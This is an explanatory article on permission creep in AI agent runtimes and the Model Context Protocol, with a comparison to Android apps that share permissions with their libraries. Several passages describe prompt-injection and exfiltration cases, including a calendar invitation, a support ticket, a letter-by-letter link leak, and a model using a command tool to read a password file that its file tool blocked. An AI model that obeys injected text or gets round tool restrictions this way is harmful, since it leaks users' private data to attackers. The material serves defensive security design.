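# Permission creep from bundling many tools inside one agent runtime

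## What is an agent runtime, and what is permission creep?

An agent runtime is the program that runs an AI agent. A language model by itself only produces text. The runtime passes the requests in that text to tools, which are functions such as reading a file or sending an email, and returns the results to the model. Permission creep is the growth of a program's access over time, as people add permissions for new needs and keep the old ones. It is relevant to agent runtimes because a runtime usually runs many tools under one set of permissions, called a shared policy. To let every tool work, the policy must allow whatever any of them needs, so each tool gains access meant for the others.

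Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. A program that offers tools through the protocol is an MCP server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard and warns that its spread has outpaced the development of its security model. Some tools are instead part of the runtime, and some come in an agent skill, a package of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task.

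### One request from start to finish

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to write documentation for a folder of source code. The agent has two MCP servers. FileSystem provides one tool for reading files and another for writing them, and Fetch provides a tool for downloading web pages.

The runtime first requests a list of tools from each server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs this exchange, each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies the tool's arguments in machine-readable form. An entry may also have annotations, which describe the tool's behavior. The runtime must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The runtime then gives the model the user's request and the list.

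The model then produces either an answer for the user or a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, such as the file-reading tool and the path of a source file. The runtime sends the call to the server that offers the tool. The server runs the tool, and the runtime adds the result to the text that the model processes on its next turn. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model produces a final answer or the runtime stops it, for instance after a timeout or too many calls. In the documentation example, the loop may include reading the source files and downloading a page about a programming interface that the code uses. It ends with a call that writes a README file into the folder.

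The model selects a tool from a list but doesn't open files or run anything itself. Whichever program executes the call does so with its own access. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the runtime that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. The loop also mixes text from different sources, so a downloaded web page ends up in the same input as the user's instructions.

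In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that coordinates the model and the connections. It creates one client, a connecting component, for each server. The host and its clients make up the agent runtime. The MCP documentation gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. By design, a server should receive only the context it needs, and should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host is responsible for enforcing security policy and consent.

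That separation covers messages but does not by itself cover files or network connections, because MCP defines only the messages and the roles and leaves safety to the application and its engineers, as Bühler and colleagues note. Two servers that never exchange a message can still open the same files if they run on the same computer under the same account.

### Where a tool's access comes from

A tool's access can come from the operating system, a sandbox, stored tokens or the list of tools shown to the model. A restriction in one of these places does not apply in the others.

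The operating system attaches file permissions to user accounts, and a program that another program starts normally runs under the same account. The runtime launches many local MCP servers this way, as subprocesses, and communicates with them through standard input and output (the "stdio transport"). Each server therefore has the user's own file access, even though no one chose to grant it. The Fetch server in the example needs the network but none of the user's documents. Without further restriction, it could still read the user's private keys and tax returns. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport is not a sandbox.

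The default is practical because a local server often exists to work on the user's files, and the operating system can't determine from a tool's name or schema which files those are. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tools that run as functions inside the runtime, tools that call an outside service directly, and tools that run in a separate server process, as MCP tools do. A function inside the runtime has very little isolation from it. A separate process has a clear boundary, but a local server usually runs under the same user account as the runtime, so the separation alone doesn't limit its access to the user's files.

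A sandbox restricts a running process to part of what its account would otherwise allow, for example one folder and no network access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends, but does not require, that runtimes launch local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges and let users grant access to particular folders or the network when a server needs it. A single sandbox around the whole runtime gives every tool inside it the same permissions, while a separate sandbox around each server can give each one its own.

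Accounts and sandboxes control access on the local computer, while online services use tokens. A token is a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting permission, a token carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading a calendar or writing to a code repository. The MCP server typically stores the token and sends it with its requests. Huang, Dai and colleagues explain that the service can then identify the server, but not the agent behind the call or its purpose. They also observe that many servers obtain authorization once and reuse it for later calls, regardless of who makes them. A remote MCP server, which runs on someone else's machine, has no automatic access to the user's disk, but it may hold tokens for the user's email, files and calendar.

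The tool list is a different sort of control because it limits the model rather than the code. The Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to return only the tools that the caller's granted scopes permit. If a runtime leaves the email tool off the list, the model has no email tool to call. But the remaining tools keep whatever access their processes and tokens give them, so a general-purpose tool, such as one that runs arbitrary commands, may still be able to send an email.

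Many runtimes also prompt the user to approve a call before it runs, and the specification recommends that a person always be able to deny one. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *My Credentials, Please* that this safeguard is limited for local servers. The user decides whether the call runs based on its name and arguments, but approving it does not restrict the server process to the operation described in the prompt.

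### The security concepts

Security engineers judge all these grants by least privilege, the principle that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle its classic statement in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A weather tool that can only contact one weather service satisfies it. Over-privilege is granted access that the job does not need. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national agencies, gives the example of a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's data.

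Ambient authority is access that code has because of where it runs or on whose behalf, regardless of its current task. For example, a text-formatting tool that runs under a user's account has ambient authority over the user's photographs, although formatting text never involves them. The code does not have to present anything tied to the task to use this access. Ambient authority is a common source of over-privilege, which is access beyond what the code needs, because an account's permissions are rarely as narrow as one tool's job.

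A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff gave its compiler, the program that translated users' code, permission to write files anywhere in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

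The compiler's code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when the staff added the license. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the license, with no way to specify which one it was using when it opened a particular file.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a phishing email whose hidden purpose is to make an email-monitoring agent download malware. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. The sender of the email has no access to the victim's computer, but the agent does, and the injected text gets the agent to use that access on the sender's behalf. A tool's permissions therefore matter even when its own code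 is not malicious, because an attacker who can influence the model's choice of tool and arguments can use whatever access that tool has.

### Over-privilege, bundling and creep

Writers on agent security often use "over-privilege" and "creep" interchangeably, and they seldom have a separate term for tools sharing permissions. The Australian guidance, for instance, calls the calendar bot's access "scope creep", though the designers granted too much access at the outset and it didn't grow afterwards. The distinctions matter because fixing one problem can leave the others in place.

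A single tool is over-privileged when it has more access than its job requires. The NSA reports such a case in the MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store code. Users gave the server blanket permission to act for them, which let its tools read and write across both public and private repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could copy material from a private repository into a public one. The server would be over-privileged even if it were the only one the agent had, and the fix is a narrower grant, such as a token limited to one repository.

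Bundling means that several tools share one set of permissions, and it can do harm even when no permission looks excessive. Suppose an administrator puts the documentation agent in a sandbox that allows access only to the source folder and the web, both of which the agent needs. An auditor who compared the agent's permissions with its task would find nothing to remove. But the Fetch server can now read the source code, which it has no reason to do, and the FileSystem server can send that code to any address on the web. The auditor would find these excess permissions only by checking each tool separately.

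The Australian guidance describes a hypothetical example of the same situation on a larger scale. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges through it, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The agent also has more access than it needs, so the example involves both over-privilege and bundling. Trimming that access would reduce the damage, but as long as the agent has to approve payments, a tool that shares its permissions can approve them too.

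Permission creep occurs when access that once fit the job comes to exceed it, either because the access grows or because the need for it disappears. The NSA describes a server set up without restrictions to report the weather and later used to process sensitive data about the people or assets at a location. It also warns that an MCP server users have already approved can often change its capabilities or data access without new approval.

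OAuth scopes can accumulate even when every party follows the guidance. Under the Model Context Protocol's security advice, a runtime should start with a minimal set of scopes and request more when an operation needs them. Each new request should also include all the scopes it has requested before, so that it does not lose permissions it already holds. An agent that starts with permission to read files and once needs to delete one will request both permissions from then on. This spares the user repeated consent screens, but the deletion scope stays in the set until someone removes it or lets it expire.

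Tools in a bundled runtime share one policy, so permission creep in one tool extends to all of them. If the user of the documentation agent installs an email tool and widens the policy to let it work, the FileSystem and Fetch servers can also reach the mail service. They keep that access after the email tool is uninstalled, unless someone edits the policy.

Hardy's compiler shows that fixing one problem can leave the other in place. The compiler was over-privileged because its license covered a whole directory when it needed only one file. Tymshare could have protected the billing records by limiting the license to the statistics file. But the code that wrote debugging output would still have shared the license with the code that wrote statistics, so a user who named the statistics file as the destination for debugging output could have overwritten it.

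## Why does combining tools loosen the policy for all of them?

Tymshare's compiler did two jobs under one license, and a runtime with a shared policy extends that arrangement to every tool it runs. A short argument about sets gives the least access that such a policy can grant. Let N(t) be the set of permissions that tool t needs to do its job, and let P be the set that the shared policy grants. Every tool holds all of P, because the policy doesn't distinguish one tool from another. Tool t works only if P contains everything in N(t). If all n tools must work, P must therefore contain

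N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ),

which is the union of their needs, meaning every permission that at least one tool requires.

A policy shared by all the tools in a runtime can forbid something only if none of them needs it. An administrator may want to keep a runtime off the network, and nine of its ten tools may work offline. If the tenth needs the network, the policy has to allow network access for all ten.

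The argument holds even if the administrator is careful and no tool is malicious. It gives the minimum amount by which the policy loosens, and ordinary over-privilege, such as granting the whole disk to a tool that needs one folder, loosens it further. The same argument applies to any program whose parts share one set of permissions, including an Android app and the libraries built into it.

### Five tools and six permissions

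Suppose an assistant has a calendar reader, a file search, a web fetcher, a mail sender and a test runner, which runs a programmer's automated tests. Together they need six permissions: reading the calendar (calendar.read), reading files (fs.read), writing files (fs.write), running programs (exec), opening outbound network connections (net.out) and sending mail (mail.send).

| Tool | Permissions it needs | Permissions it gets | Excess |
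|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar reader | calendar.read | 6 | 5 |
| File search | fs.read | 6 | 5 |
| Web fetcher | net.out | 6 | 5 |
| Test runner | fs.read, fs.write, exec | 6 | 3 |
| Mail sender | mail.send | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 30 | 23 |

With five tools and six permissions, the shared policy grants 30 tool-permission pairs. The tools need only 7 of them, so the other 23 (77%) are excess. For example, the mail sender can run programs, and the calendar reader can overwrite files. On its own, the calendar reader could work under a policy that forbids five of the six permissions, but the shared policy must allow all six.

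Now the user adds a payment tool, which needs one new permission. Six tools sharing seven permissions make 42 pairs of tool and permission. The tools need only 8 of these, so the other 34, or 81%, are excess. The payment tool needs only one of the 12 new pairs. Another five let the older tools make payments, and the remaining six give the payment tool access to the calendar, files, programs, network and mail.

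In the simplest case, each of n tools needs one permission that no other tool needs. A shared policy then creates n² tool-permission pairs, of which n are needed and n(n − 1) are excess. With 10 tools, 90 of 100 pairs are excess, and with 50 tools, 2,450 of 2,500 are. When needs differ in size or overlap, the excess share is 1 − (average number of permissions a tool needs ÷ number of permissions in the policy). Overlap reduces the excess, and tools that all need the same permissions can share a policy with none. Adding a second file search tool would give the existing five tools no new permissions, but the new tool would receive five it doesn't need.

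These counts treat all permissions as equal, but an unneeded permission to run programs is far more dangerous than an unneeded permission to read a calendar. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Suresh Babu, 2026) addresses a similar problem by weighting the tools that a model can see according to their danger. Read-only tools get a weight of 0, tools that make reversible changes get 1, and tools that send, delete, share or pay get 4. By that scale, most of the harm in adding the payment tool comes from the five older tools that can now make payments. However, the scale gives reading no weight, even though data leaks begin with reading.

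The counts also depend on how finely the policy divides access. A policy that allows outbound connections only to listed addresses grants less than one that opens the whole internet. But even narrow permissions combine into a union that all the tools share. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock*, a paper on a sandbox for agent-run code, that permission to contact an approved service may also let a program reach endpoints that an attacker controls at the same address. They consider rules that restrict the request type and the path within a site more useful for agents.

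### Why the shared grant seldom shrinks

When a user installs a tool t, the policy grows from P to P ∪ N(t), and it seldom shrinks again when the user removes the tool. This accounts for much permission creep. It happens mainly because a missing permission makes a tool fail, so somebody notices and grants it, while an unneeded permission produces no error message to prompt its removal.

Removing a permission also requires information that a shared policy doesn't contain. Suppose the user of the six-tool assistant removes the test runner. The permissions to write files and run programs can go, because no other tool needs them, but the permission to read files must stay for the file search. The policy lists the seven permissions but not which tools they were for. An administrator has to work that out or risk breaking something, so it is easier to leave the policy alone. The five remaining tools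 then hold 35 tool-permission pairs and need 5, so the excess rises from 81% to 86%, even though the removed tool needed the most permissions. Removing the two unneeded permissions would have lowered the excess to 80%.

Engineers working with OAuth tokens chose to let permissions accumulate to fix a failure. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Ahmet Soormally describes a test at the software company WunderGraph. The company's MCP server had one tool that looked up employees and another that updated their records, and each required its own scope. Soormally connected an official example client with a read-only token, and the lookup worked. When the client called the update tool, the server rejected the call and specified the missing write scope, so the client requested a new token with only that scope. The new token could no longer read, so the next lookup failed, and the client replaced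 the write scope with the read scope. This cycle repeated endlessly, reopening the browser window for granting permission each time.

Soormally proposed that the server name only the scopes an operation needs and that the client add them to the scopes it already has. The July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol includes this rule for clients. This ends the loop, but the token sent with a simple lookup then also permits updates. The two tools now share a policy inside one server, even though the developer gave each its own scope.

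Some of the Model Context Protocol's security guidance adds to this growth in permissions. The guidance favors a small initial set of scopes, but it also recommends that a server asking for more include related scopes that commonly work together, to spare the user repeated prompts. If the server names no scopes at first, the client requests every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose client seldom knows enough to choose. Revoking a broad token later interrupts every workflow that relies on it. The guidance adds that without measurements, over-broad requests come to seem normal.

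### Harm from combinations

Suppose an administrator removes all 23 excess pairs, so that each of the five original tools has exactly what it needs. The calendar reader, the file search and the test runner can still read private data. The web fetcher and the mail sender can still send data out, since a web address can carry text to whoever runs the site. Any of the three readers can supply data to either of the two senders, which makes 3 × 2 = 6 possible leak paths. One more reader would add two paths, and one more sender would add three.

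Under the shared policy, each tool's code could leak data by itself, because it could both read files and use the network. Under exact policies no single tool can do both, so a leak requires something to carry data from one tool to another. The model does this routinely. A user who asks the model to email a summary of next week's appointments wants it to carry data from the calendar reader to the mail sender. A leak through the model doesn't depend on an excess permission, so it is separate from the danger in the union argument.

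A leak therefore happens only if something leads the model to send data to the wrong place, and prompt injection can do that. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an agent is exposed to data theft when it has access to private data, processes untrusted content and can communicate externally. He argues that models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's, so anyone who controls part of the text a model receives can ask the agent to fetch private data and send it out.

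The five-tool assistant has all three capabilities, and removing the web fetcher would not break the combination. Outsiders can often put text into a calendar by sending an invitation, so the calendar reader also takes in untrusted content. An invitation could tell the agent to find a tax return with the file search and mail it to a stranger. Model Context Protocol's blog post on tool annotations describes a similar demonstration, in which researchers used a malicious event description, a calendar server and a tool that executes code on the user's machine. The post concludes that risk is a property of the session, meaning the whole set of tools in use. The safety of an email search tool, for example, depends on what else the agent can call.

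One server can be enough if its tools cover all three capabilities. Willison's example is the GitHub server that the NSA also criticized. It could read public issues, which anyone can write, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed material from private repositories.

More often, the user assembles the combination. In *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) imagine a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, two systems for tracking work, email and customer support, each for an ordinary purpose. A customer then writes a support ticket claiming that, to debug a problem, the agent must collect the logs from every data warehouse it can access and upload them to a certain address. The customer has no account on the warehouse but could get its data through the agent's. In the past, engineers would have built the link between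 two such systems and reviewed its security. MCP lets users make the connection themselves, and Errico and colleagues doubt that people without technical training will recognize the risk. Willison points out that the makers of a single product can close a leak when someone reports it, but they can't protect a user who combines tools from several sources.

The trifecta concerns data theft, but some other harmful combinations need only untrusted content and one consequential tool. If the assistant also has the payment tool, for example, a false invoice in an email could lead to a payment without the agent reading anything private.

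Whether an agent with all three capabilities leaks data in practice depends on how often injected text misleads its model, and recent models resist much better than those of 2025. Willison reports on a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, against its coding agent, Claude Code, in "auto mode", which replaces most user approvals with automated checks. None of the 720 attempts against three current models succeeded. This is strong evidence of progress, but 72 scenarios can't rule out rare failures. Even if they were a random sample of all attacks, a true success rate of up to about 4% would be compatible with no successes. Real attackers can also keep looking for a text that works, so their attacks aren't a random sample.

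Willison would like more independent confirmation and suggests a possible attack. An attacker could write a software package's instructions so that the agent, before running the tests, downloads files with a helper program that steals data. Automated checks might miss this because programmers follow similar instructions every day.

In the same month, Willison described a leak that Ayush Paul had discovered in Anthropic's ordinary chat product. The product's web tool would not visit addresses that the model made up, so the model could not write private data into an address. But the tool did follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told the model to find the user's profile by navigating letter by letter. The sequence of visits spelled out the user's name, and the method also revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic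 closed the gap by stopping the tool from following such links. The web fetcher counts as a sender in the five-tool example because, as this leak shows, a tool that only reads web pages can be used to send data.

### When tools don't share a policy

The union argument depends on one policy applying to every tool and staying the same while the tools run. If either condition is false, the policy doesn't have to grant every tool the permissions that the other tools need.

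Both premises hold for some popular agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents such as OpenClaw and Nanobot, which people install on their own computers. Every component of these agents, from the code that loads skills to the code that checks permissions, runs with the full privileges of the user who starts the agent, and no internal boundary would contain a fault in one of them. Zhang and colleagues contrast these products with programming frameworks, where the developer who builds an agent decides what access the finished program has.

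A policy can instead grant permissions to each tool separately. In the five-tool example, it could contain exactly the 7 pairs of tool and permission that the tools need. *Agentao* (2026) presents a runtime built this way. For each proposed call, it checks the tool, the arguments, the current state of the runtime and the active policy, then allows the call, denies it or asks the user. It can let the mail sender send a message while denying a file search outside a certain folder. Asking the user also relaxes the requirement that every tool must always work, since a permission that a tool rarely needs can wait for approval.

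Restrictions on the running program matter too, because a check before a tool call doesn't limit what the tool's code does once it starts. NVIDIA describes such restrictions in OpenShell, its sandbox for agents. When a program opens a network connection, OpenShell identifies the program and checks whether the policy allows it to reach that destination. For example, the programs that install Python packages can't contact GitHub's API, and GitHub's command-line program can't contact the Python package index. OpenShell's file rules, however, apply to the agent process regardless of which tool it is using, so every tool gets the file access that any of them needs. Tools that run as the same program also share network access, because the network rules distinguish only between programs.

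Separate processes with separate credentials have a similar effect. If each Model Context Protocol (MCP) server runs in its own sandbox, the file search tool never receives the mail tool's access. For remote servers, MCP's authorization rules require each token to specify its intended server, and servers must reject tokens meant for others. The growth of scopes in Soormally's test therefore stays within one server, though tools on that server can still share its token.

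A policy can also change during a task. Wang and Zheng give the example of a coding agent that installs packages and then runs tests. Installation needs network access and permission to write to the package folder, but the tests should have neither. A fixed policy must allow both throughout. Their sandbox can detect when the test program starts and then withdraw network access. It adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, whereas they put the startup time of Docker, a common container system, at roughly 300. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay on each one gives developers a reason to put everything in one long-lived sandbox.

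All these designs require someone to know what each tool needs. An administrator can build a shared policy by trial and error, adding permissions until nothing fails. A policy with a separate entry for each tool takes more work to write and maintain.

Exact permissions also can't stop a tool from misusing access it needs. Errico and colleagues mention an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark that secretly copied every outgoing message to attackers. A mail sender needs permission to send mail, so the server would have had no excess permissions in the counts above.

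### One model behind separate processes

Separating the tools so that each has exactly the permissions in N(t) limits its process-level authority, which is what its code can do by itself, to N(t). But the same model still calls all the tools. Its model-level authority, which is everything it can bring about through those calls, still draws on N(t₁) ∪ N(t₂) ∪ … ∪ N(tₙ), the same union that the shared policy had to contain. The model can use each permission only in the ways that the tool's interface allows, but it can pass the result of any call to any other tool.

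The five-tool assistant can leak private data even with a sandbox around each tool. For example, the web fetcher might download a page with hidden instructions to send the user's tax return to a stranger. If the model follows them, it calls the file search to read the tax return, then the mail sender to email the text to the stranger. Every process stays within its permissions, so no sandbox blocks the attack.

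The design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has the same limit. Its servers can't see into one another, but the host is responsible for combining their context, which the model needs for tasks that involve several tools. Errico and colleagues observe that isolating networks gives little protection once one agent talks to servers on both sides of the boundary. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, makes the same point about the GitHub attack, which sandboxing didn't stop because the agent itself was the privileged party that carried out the attacker's instructions.

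The two arrangements compare as follows for the five-tool assistant.

| Source of the harm | Shared policy | Exact policy for each tool |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious code in the calendar reader | The code can use all six permissions | The code can only read the calendar |
| Injected text that misleads the model | The model can call all five tools, and the test runner can use all six permissions | The model can call all five tools, each within its own permissions |

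Separation gives strong protection in the first case and some in the second. The risk in the second case comes from the test runner, which can run any program and so lets the model use permissions that the other tools' interfaces don't expose. Willison describes a November 2025 example from Antigravity, Google's programming environment. By default, its file-reading tools refused to open certain files, including one that held passwords. In a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor, the model got around this by printing the password file with the tool for running commands, which didn't apply the restriction. A tighter sandbox around the command tool could have prevented this, but not a leak that used only tools working as intended.

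Reducing a model's authority means limiting which tools it can call or which data it can combine. Iyer and Suresh Babu treat each tool visible to the model as a temporary grant of authority. An agent asked to summarize an email doesn't need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail, and if the runtime withholds them, instructions hidden in the email can't trigger them. This protection depends on the runtime rejecting calls to the tools it withholds, and it ends when a task legitimately needs both private data and a way to send it. Iyer and Suresh Babu also acknowledge that their risk labels, which describe one tool at a time, miss tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination.

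Many useful tasks need such combinations. Wang and Zheng argue that confining a single process can't break the trifecta, because one legitimate step often requires all three capabilities. They propose splitting the work into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that processes untrusted content has no network access. A runtime can also judge a call by what came before it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) proposes a rule that can block network use after the agent has read sensitive files. Surapani and colleagues explain that ordinary permissions don't cover this because one set of relationships determines who holds authority, and another determines where information came from and where it can go. They list limiting the combined effect of an agent's separate actions among the main unsolved problems.

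Dividing a task among several agents helps only if it also divides the tools and data among them. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a framework for measuring authority in agent systems, warns that agents created by other agents may replicate authority rather than separate it. If the assistant creates a helper and gives it all five tools, the helper has the same six leak paths.

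## What did mobile apps show about code that shares one set of permissions?

Android, Google's phone operating system, has run code from several authors under one set of permissions since its release in 2008. Developers rarely write a whole app themselves and instead add libraries, which are packages of ready-made code for showing advertisements, counting users, taking payments or logging in through a social network. An app and its libraries share permissions much as the tools in a bundled agent runtime do. Researchers have examined the consequences in more than 100,000 apps.

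### One app, one set of permissions

Android gives each app its own process and user ID, and by default an app can open only its own files. If an app needs access to more, such as the camera, contact list or internet, its developer must request a permission in the manifest, a file shipped with the app. Android 2.2, released in 2010, defined 134 permissions. Until late 2015, users saw the requests when they installed an app and had to accept all of them or cancel the installation.

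When code in an app requests the phone's location, a system process looks up the app's user ID and checks whether that app holds the permission. The operating system's kernel makes a similar check for a few permissions, including internet access. Neither check distinguishes a library from the rest of the app, so a library can use any permission granted to the app.

If an app's own code needs permissions N(app) and a library needs N(lib), the manifest must request N(app) ∪ N(lib), and both get all of those permissions. Each can therefore get permissions that only the other needs. A flashlight app whose ad library uses location must request location, and the flashlight code can then read it too. If a messaging app can send texts, so can its ad library. *FLEXDROID* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2016) describes how malware disguised as the analytics library Umeng got into legitimate games in 2013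 and silently subscribed phones to a premium-rate text service.

### Permissions that no part of the app used

Some apps requested permissions that none of their code used, so sharing did not cause all of the excess. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt, Chin and colleagues measured how often this happened. They first had to find out which operations required which permissions, so they modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check and ran automated tests on its programming interface. The tests covered 85% of the interface and found permission requirements for 1,259 methods, or callable functions, while Google's documentation gave requirements for only 78.

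With these results they built Stowaway, a program that finds the calls in a compiled app, works out the largest set of permissions those calls could need, and compares it with the permissions requested in the app's manifest. They ran it on 940 apps and found about a third over-privileged. In 40 apps they also checked by hand, 39 of the 42 permissions Stowaway reported as unnecessary really were.

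Most over-privileged apps requested only a few permissions they didn't need. Among the 795 apps that Stowaway could analyze most reliably, 56% of the over-privileged ones had one extra permission, and 94% had four or fewer. Felt and colleagues concluded that developers were trying to follow least privilege but often failed because the permission system confused them. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture, which doesn't require that permission. Other developers copied bad advice from message boards or forgot to remove permissions they had used for testing.

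One of Android's safeguards may have added to the problem. Android would not automatically install an app update that requested more permissions, so a developer who expected to need a permission later had a reason to request it from the start.

Stowaway counts a permission as needed if any code in the app uses it, including a library. The one-third figure therefore reflects only permissions that no code in the app uses. It leaves out permissions that one part of the app needs and other parts receive only because they share the same set.

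Vidas, Christin and Cranor's *Curbing Android Permission Creep* (2011) describes a tool designed to catch unneeded permission requests while developers are still writing an app. The paper uses "permission creep" to mean requests beyond what an app needs, whether or not they have grown over time. The tool, an add-on for the Eclipse programming environment, first marks every permission in the app's manifest as unused. It then reads the source code and marks a permission as used when it finds a call that requires it. If any permission is still unused at the end, the tool produces an error that stops the developer from building the app.

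A brief search found six open-source apps that each had one to seven extra permissions, which shows that the problem existed but not how common it was. Vidas and colleagues also found that more than 4% of 34,000 free apps listed the same permission more than once. A duplicate grants no extra access, but it suggests that nobody had reviewed the list. The tool's main weakness was that it relied on Google's documentation to match calls with permissions. Where the documentation omitted a requirement, the tool could mark a permission for removal even though the app needed it.

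*Permission Evolution in the Android Ecosystem* (Wei, Gomez and colleagues, 2012) tracked 237 popular apps through 1,703 versions, covering at least three years for each app. Developers added a permission 857 times and removed one 183 times, or nearly five additions for each removal. Changes to Android accounted for less than 3% of either. About two-thirds of the increases included at least one permission that Android classes as "dangerous", such as access to personal data.

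An app may need more permissions because it does more, so added permissions alone don't prove creep. Wei and colleagues therefore ran Stowaway on every version. During the period, 19.6% of the apps became over-privileged, 11.6% stopped being over-privileged, and 25.2% were over-privileged throughout. Over-privilege did spread on balance, but much less than the count of added permissions suggests. These figures are approximate because Felt and colleagues built Stowaway for Android 2.2, and it may wrongly report permissions as extra in apps written for other versions.

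### What libraries added to apps

In *AdDroid*, Pearce, Felt and colleagues (2012) measured how often apps requested permissions only for their ad libraries, which share the app's permissions. They separated the ad libraries from the rest of the code in 964 apps, then used static analysis, which examines code without running it, to determine which part used each permission. They found ad libraries in 49% of the apps. Of the apps with ads, 46% requested at least one permission only for an ad library (elsewhere, their presentation gives 49%). A third of the apps that requested the user's location did so only for advertising, as did 16% of those that requested internet access.

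Shekhar, Dietz and Wallach (2012) found much the same in about 10,000 free apps. Advertising was the only reason for 15% of the requests for internet access, 26% of those for approximate location and 47% of those for a list of running apps. Stowaway would not flag any of these permissions as excess, because the advertising library uses them even though the rest of the app doesn't need them.

The shared list also did not show why an app requested each permission. A user who saw that a flashlight app requested location access could not tell whether the flashlight code or the advertising code needed it, and could not grant it to one without the other.

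### What apps gave to libraries

Libraries also got the permissions of the apps that contained them. Seo and colleagues selected 20 popular libraries from a collection of 100,000 apps and compared the permissions that each library's code could use with those in its documentation. Seventeen of the 20 could use at least one permission that the documentation didn't mention. Three ad libraries, for example, contained code that could look up the user's online accounts.

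A library can use permissions its documentation doesn't list without causing errors, by first checking whether the app holds them. If the app lacks one, the library still works normally and the developer notices nothing. A developer who relied on the documentation would have underestimated what most of these libraries could access. Agent tools can misstate their access in the same way.

The 17 libraries had the code to use these permissions, but static analysis can't establish that the code ever ran. Seo and colleagues did observe it running in one case, when the analytics library Flurry read the phone's unique hardware number from inside the Yahoo News app. Flurry's documentation didn't list the permission for doing so. Seo and colleagues chose only libraries that used at least one of 16 privacy-sensitive permissions, so the figure of 17 in 20 doesn't apply to libraries in general.

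The same library often appears in several apps on a phone, and its maker can combine the data that each copy collects. *Intra-Library Collusion* (Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic, 2017) describes how. Suppose a weather app can read the user's location, a dialer can read the contacts, and both contain the same ad library. Each copy of the library can read only one of these, but both can send their data to the ad company with the phone's identifier, which lets the company match the two. The company can therefore draw on the combined permissions of all the apps that contain its library, as far as the library's code uses them.

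To estimate how many people this could affect, Taylor and colleagues analyzed nearly 15,000 apps with more than a million downloads each, then checked which of them were on 30,444 phones whose owners had volunteered usage data. On 57.6% of the phones, at least one library could get more permissions by pooling them across apps than it had in any single app. The gain was usually one permission, but in 31% of cases it was two or more. When they repeated the analysis with 2014 versions of the same apps, the share of phones affected was 46%, compared with 57% for the newer versions.

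They had no evidence that any company actually pooled data this way, since it would happen on the company's own servers, where outsiders can't observe it. They also assumed that users had granted every permission in each manifest, which probably overstates the access somewhat. The scenario suggests that running agents in separate runtimes doesn't fully isolate their data if the runtimes use servers from the same vendor. A vendor whose MCP server runs in both a company's sales agent and its hiring agent could combine their data.

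### Moving a library into its own process

The most direct remedy is to run the ad library outside the app. In AdSplit, which Shekhar and colleagues proposed, an app specifies which ad library it wants, and Android starts the advertisement as a separate process with its own user ID and permissions. The advertisement appears in part of the app's screen, and a separate advertising service passes it the user's taps and verifies that the advertisement is visible and the taps are genuine. The app no longer has to request permissions for its advertising, and the advertising gets none of the app's permissions.

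The check on taps was meant to appeal to advertisers. An app can tamper with an ad library that runs inside it, so a dishonest developer can fake clicks to earn money.

To convert existing apps, Shekhar and colleagues wrote a program that replaces the ad library with a small piece of code that forwards each call to the separate process. This worked for one library, but they found several obstacles to wider use. Somebody has to install the advertising program and decide which permissions it gets. The researchers didn't want to let apps install other companies' code, and they saw no good way to choose permissions for a library that can work with or without the user's location. Android can stop any process to free memory, so an app could lose its advertisement while communicating with it. They concluded that it would be easier to build one advertising program into Android and have it display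 advertisements as web pages.

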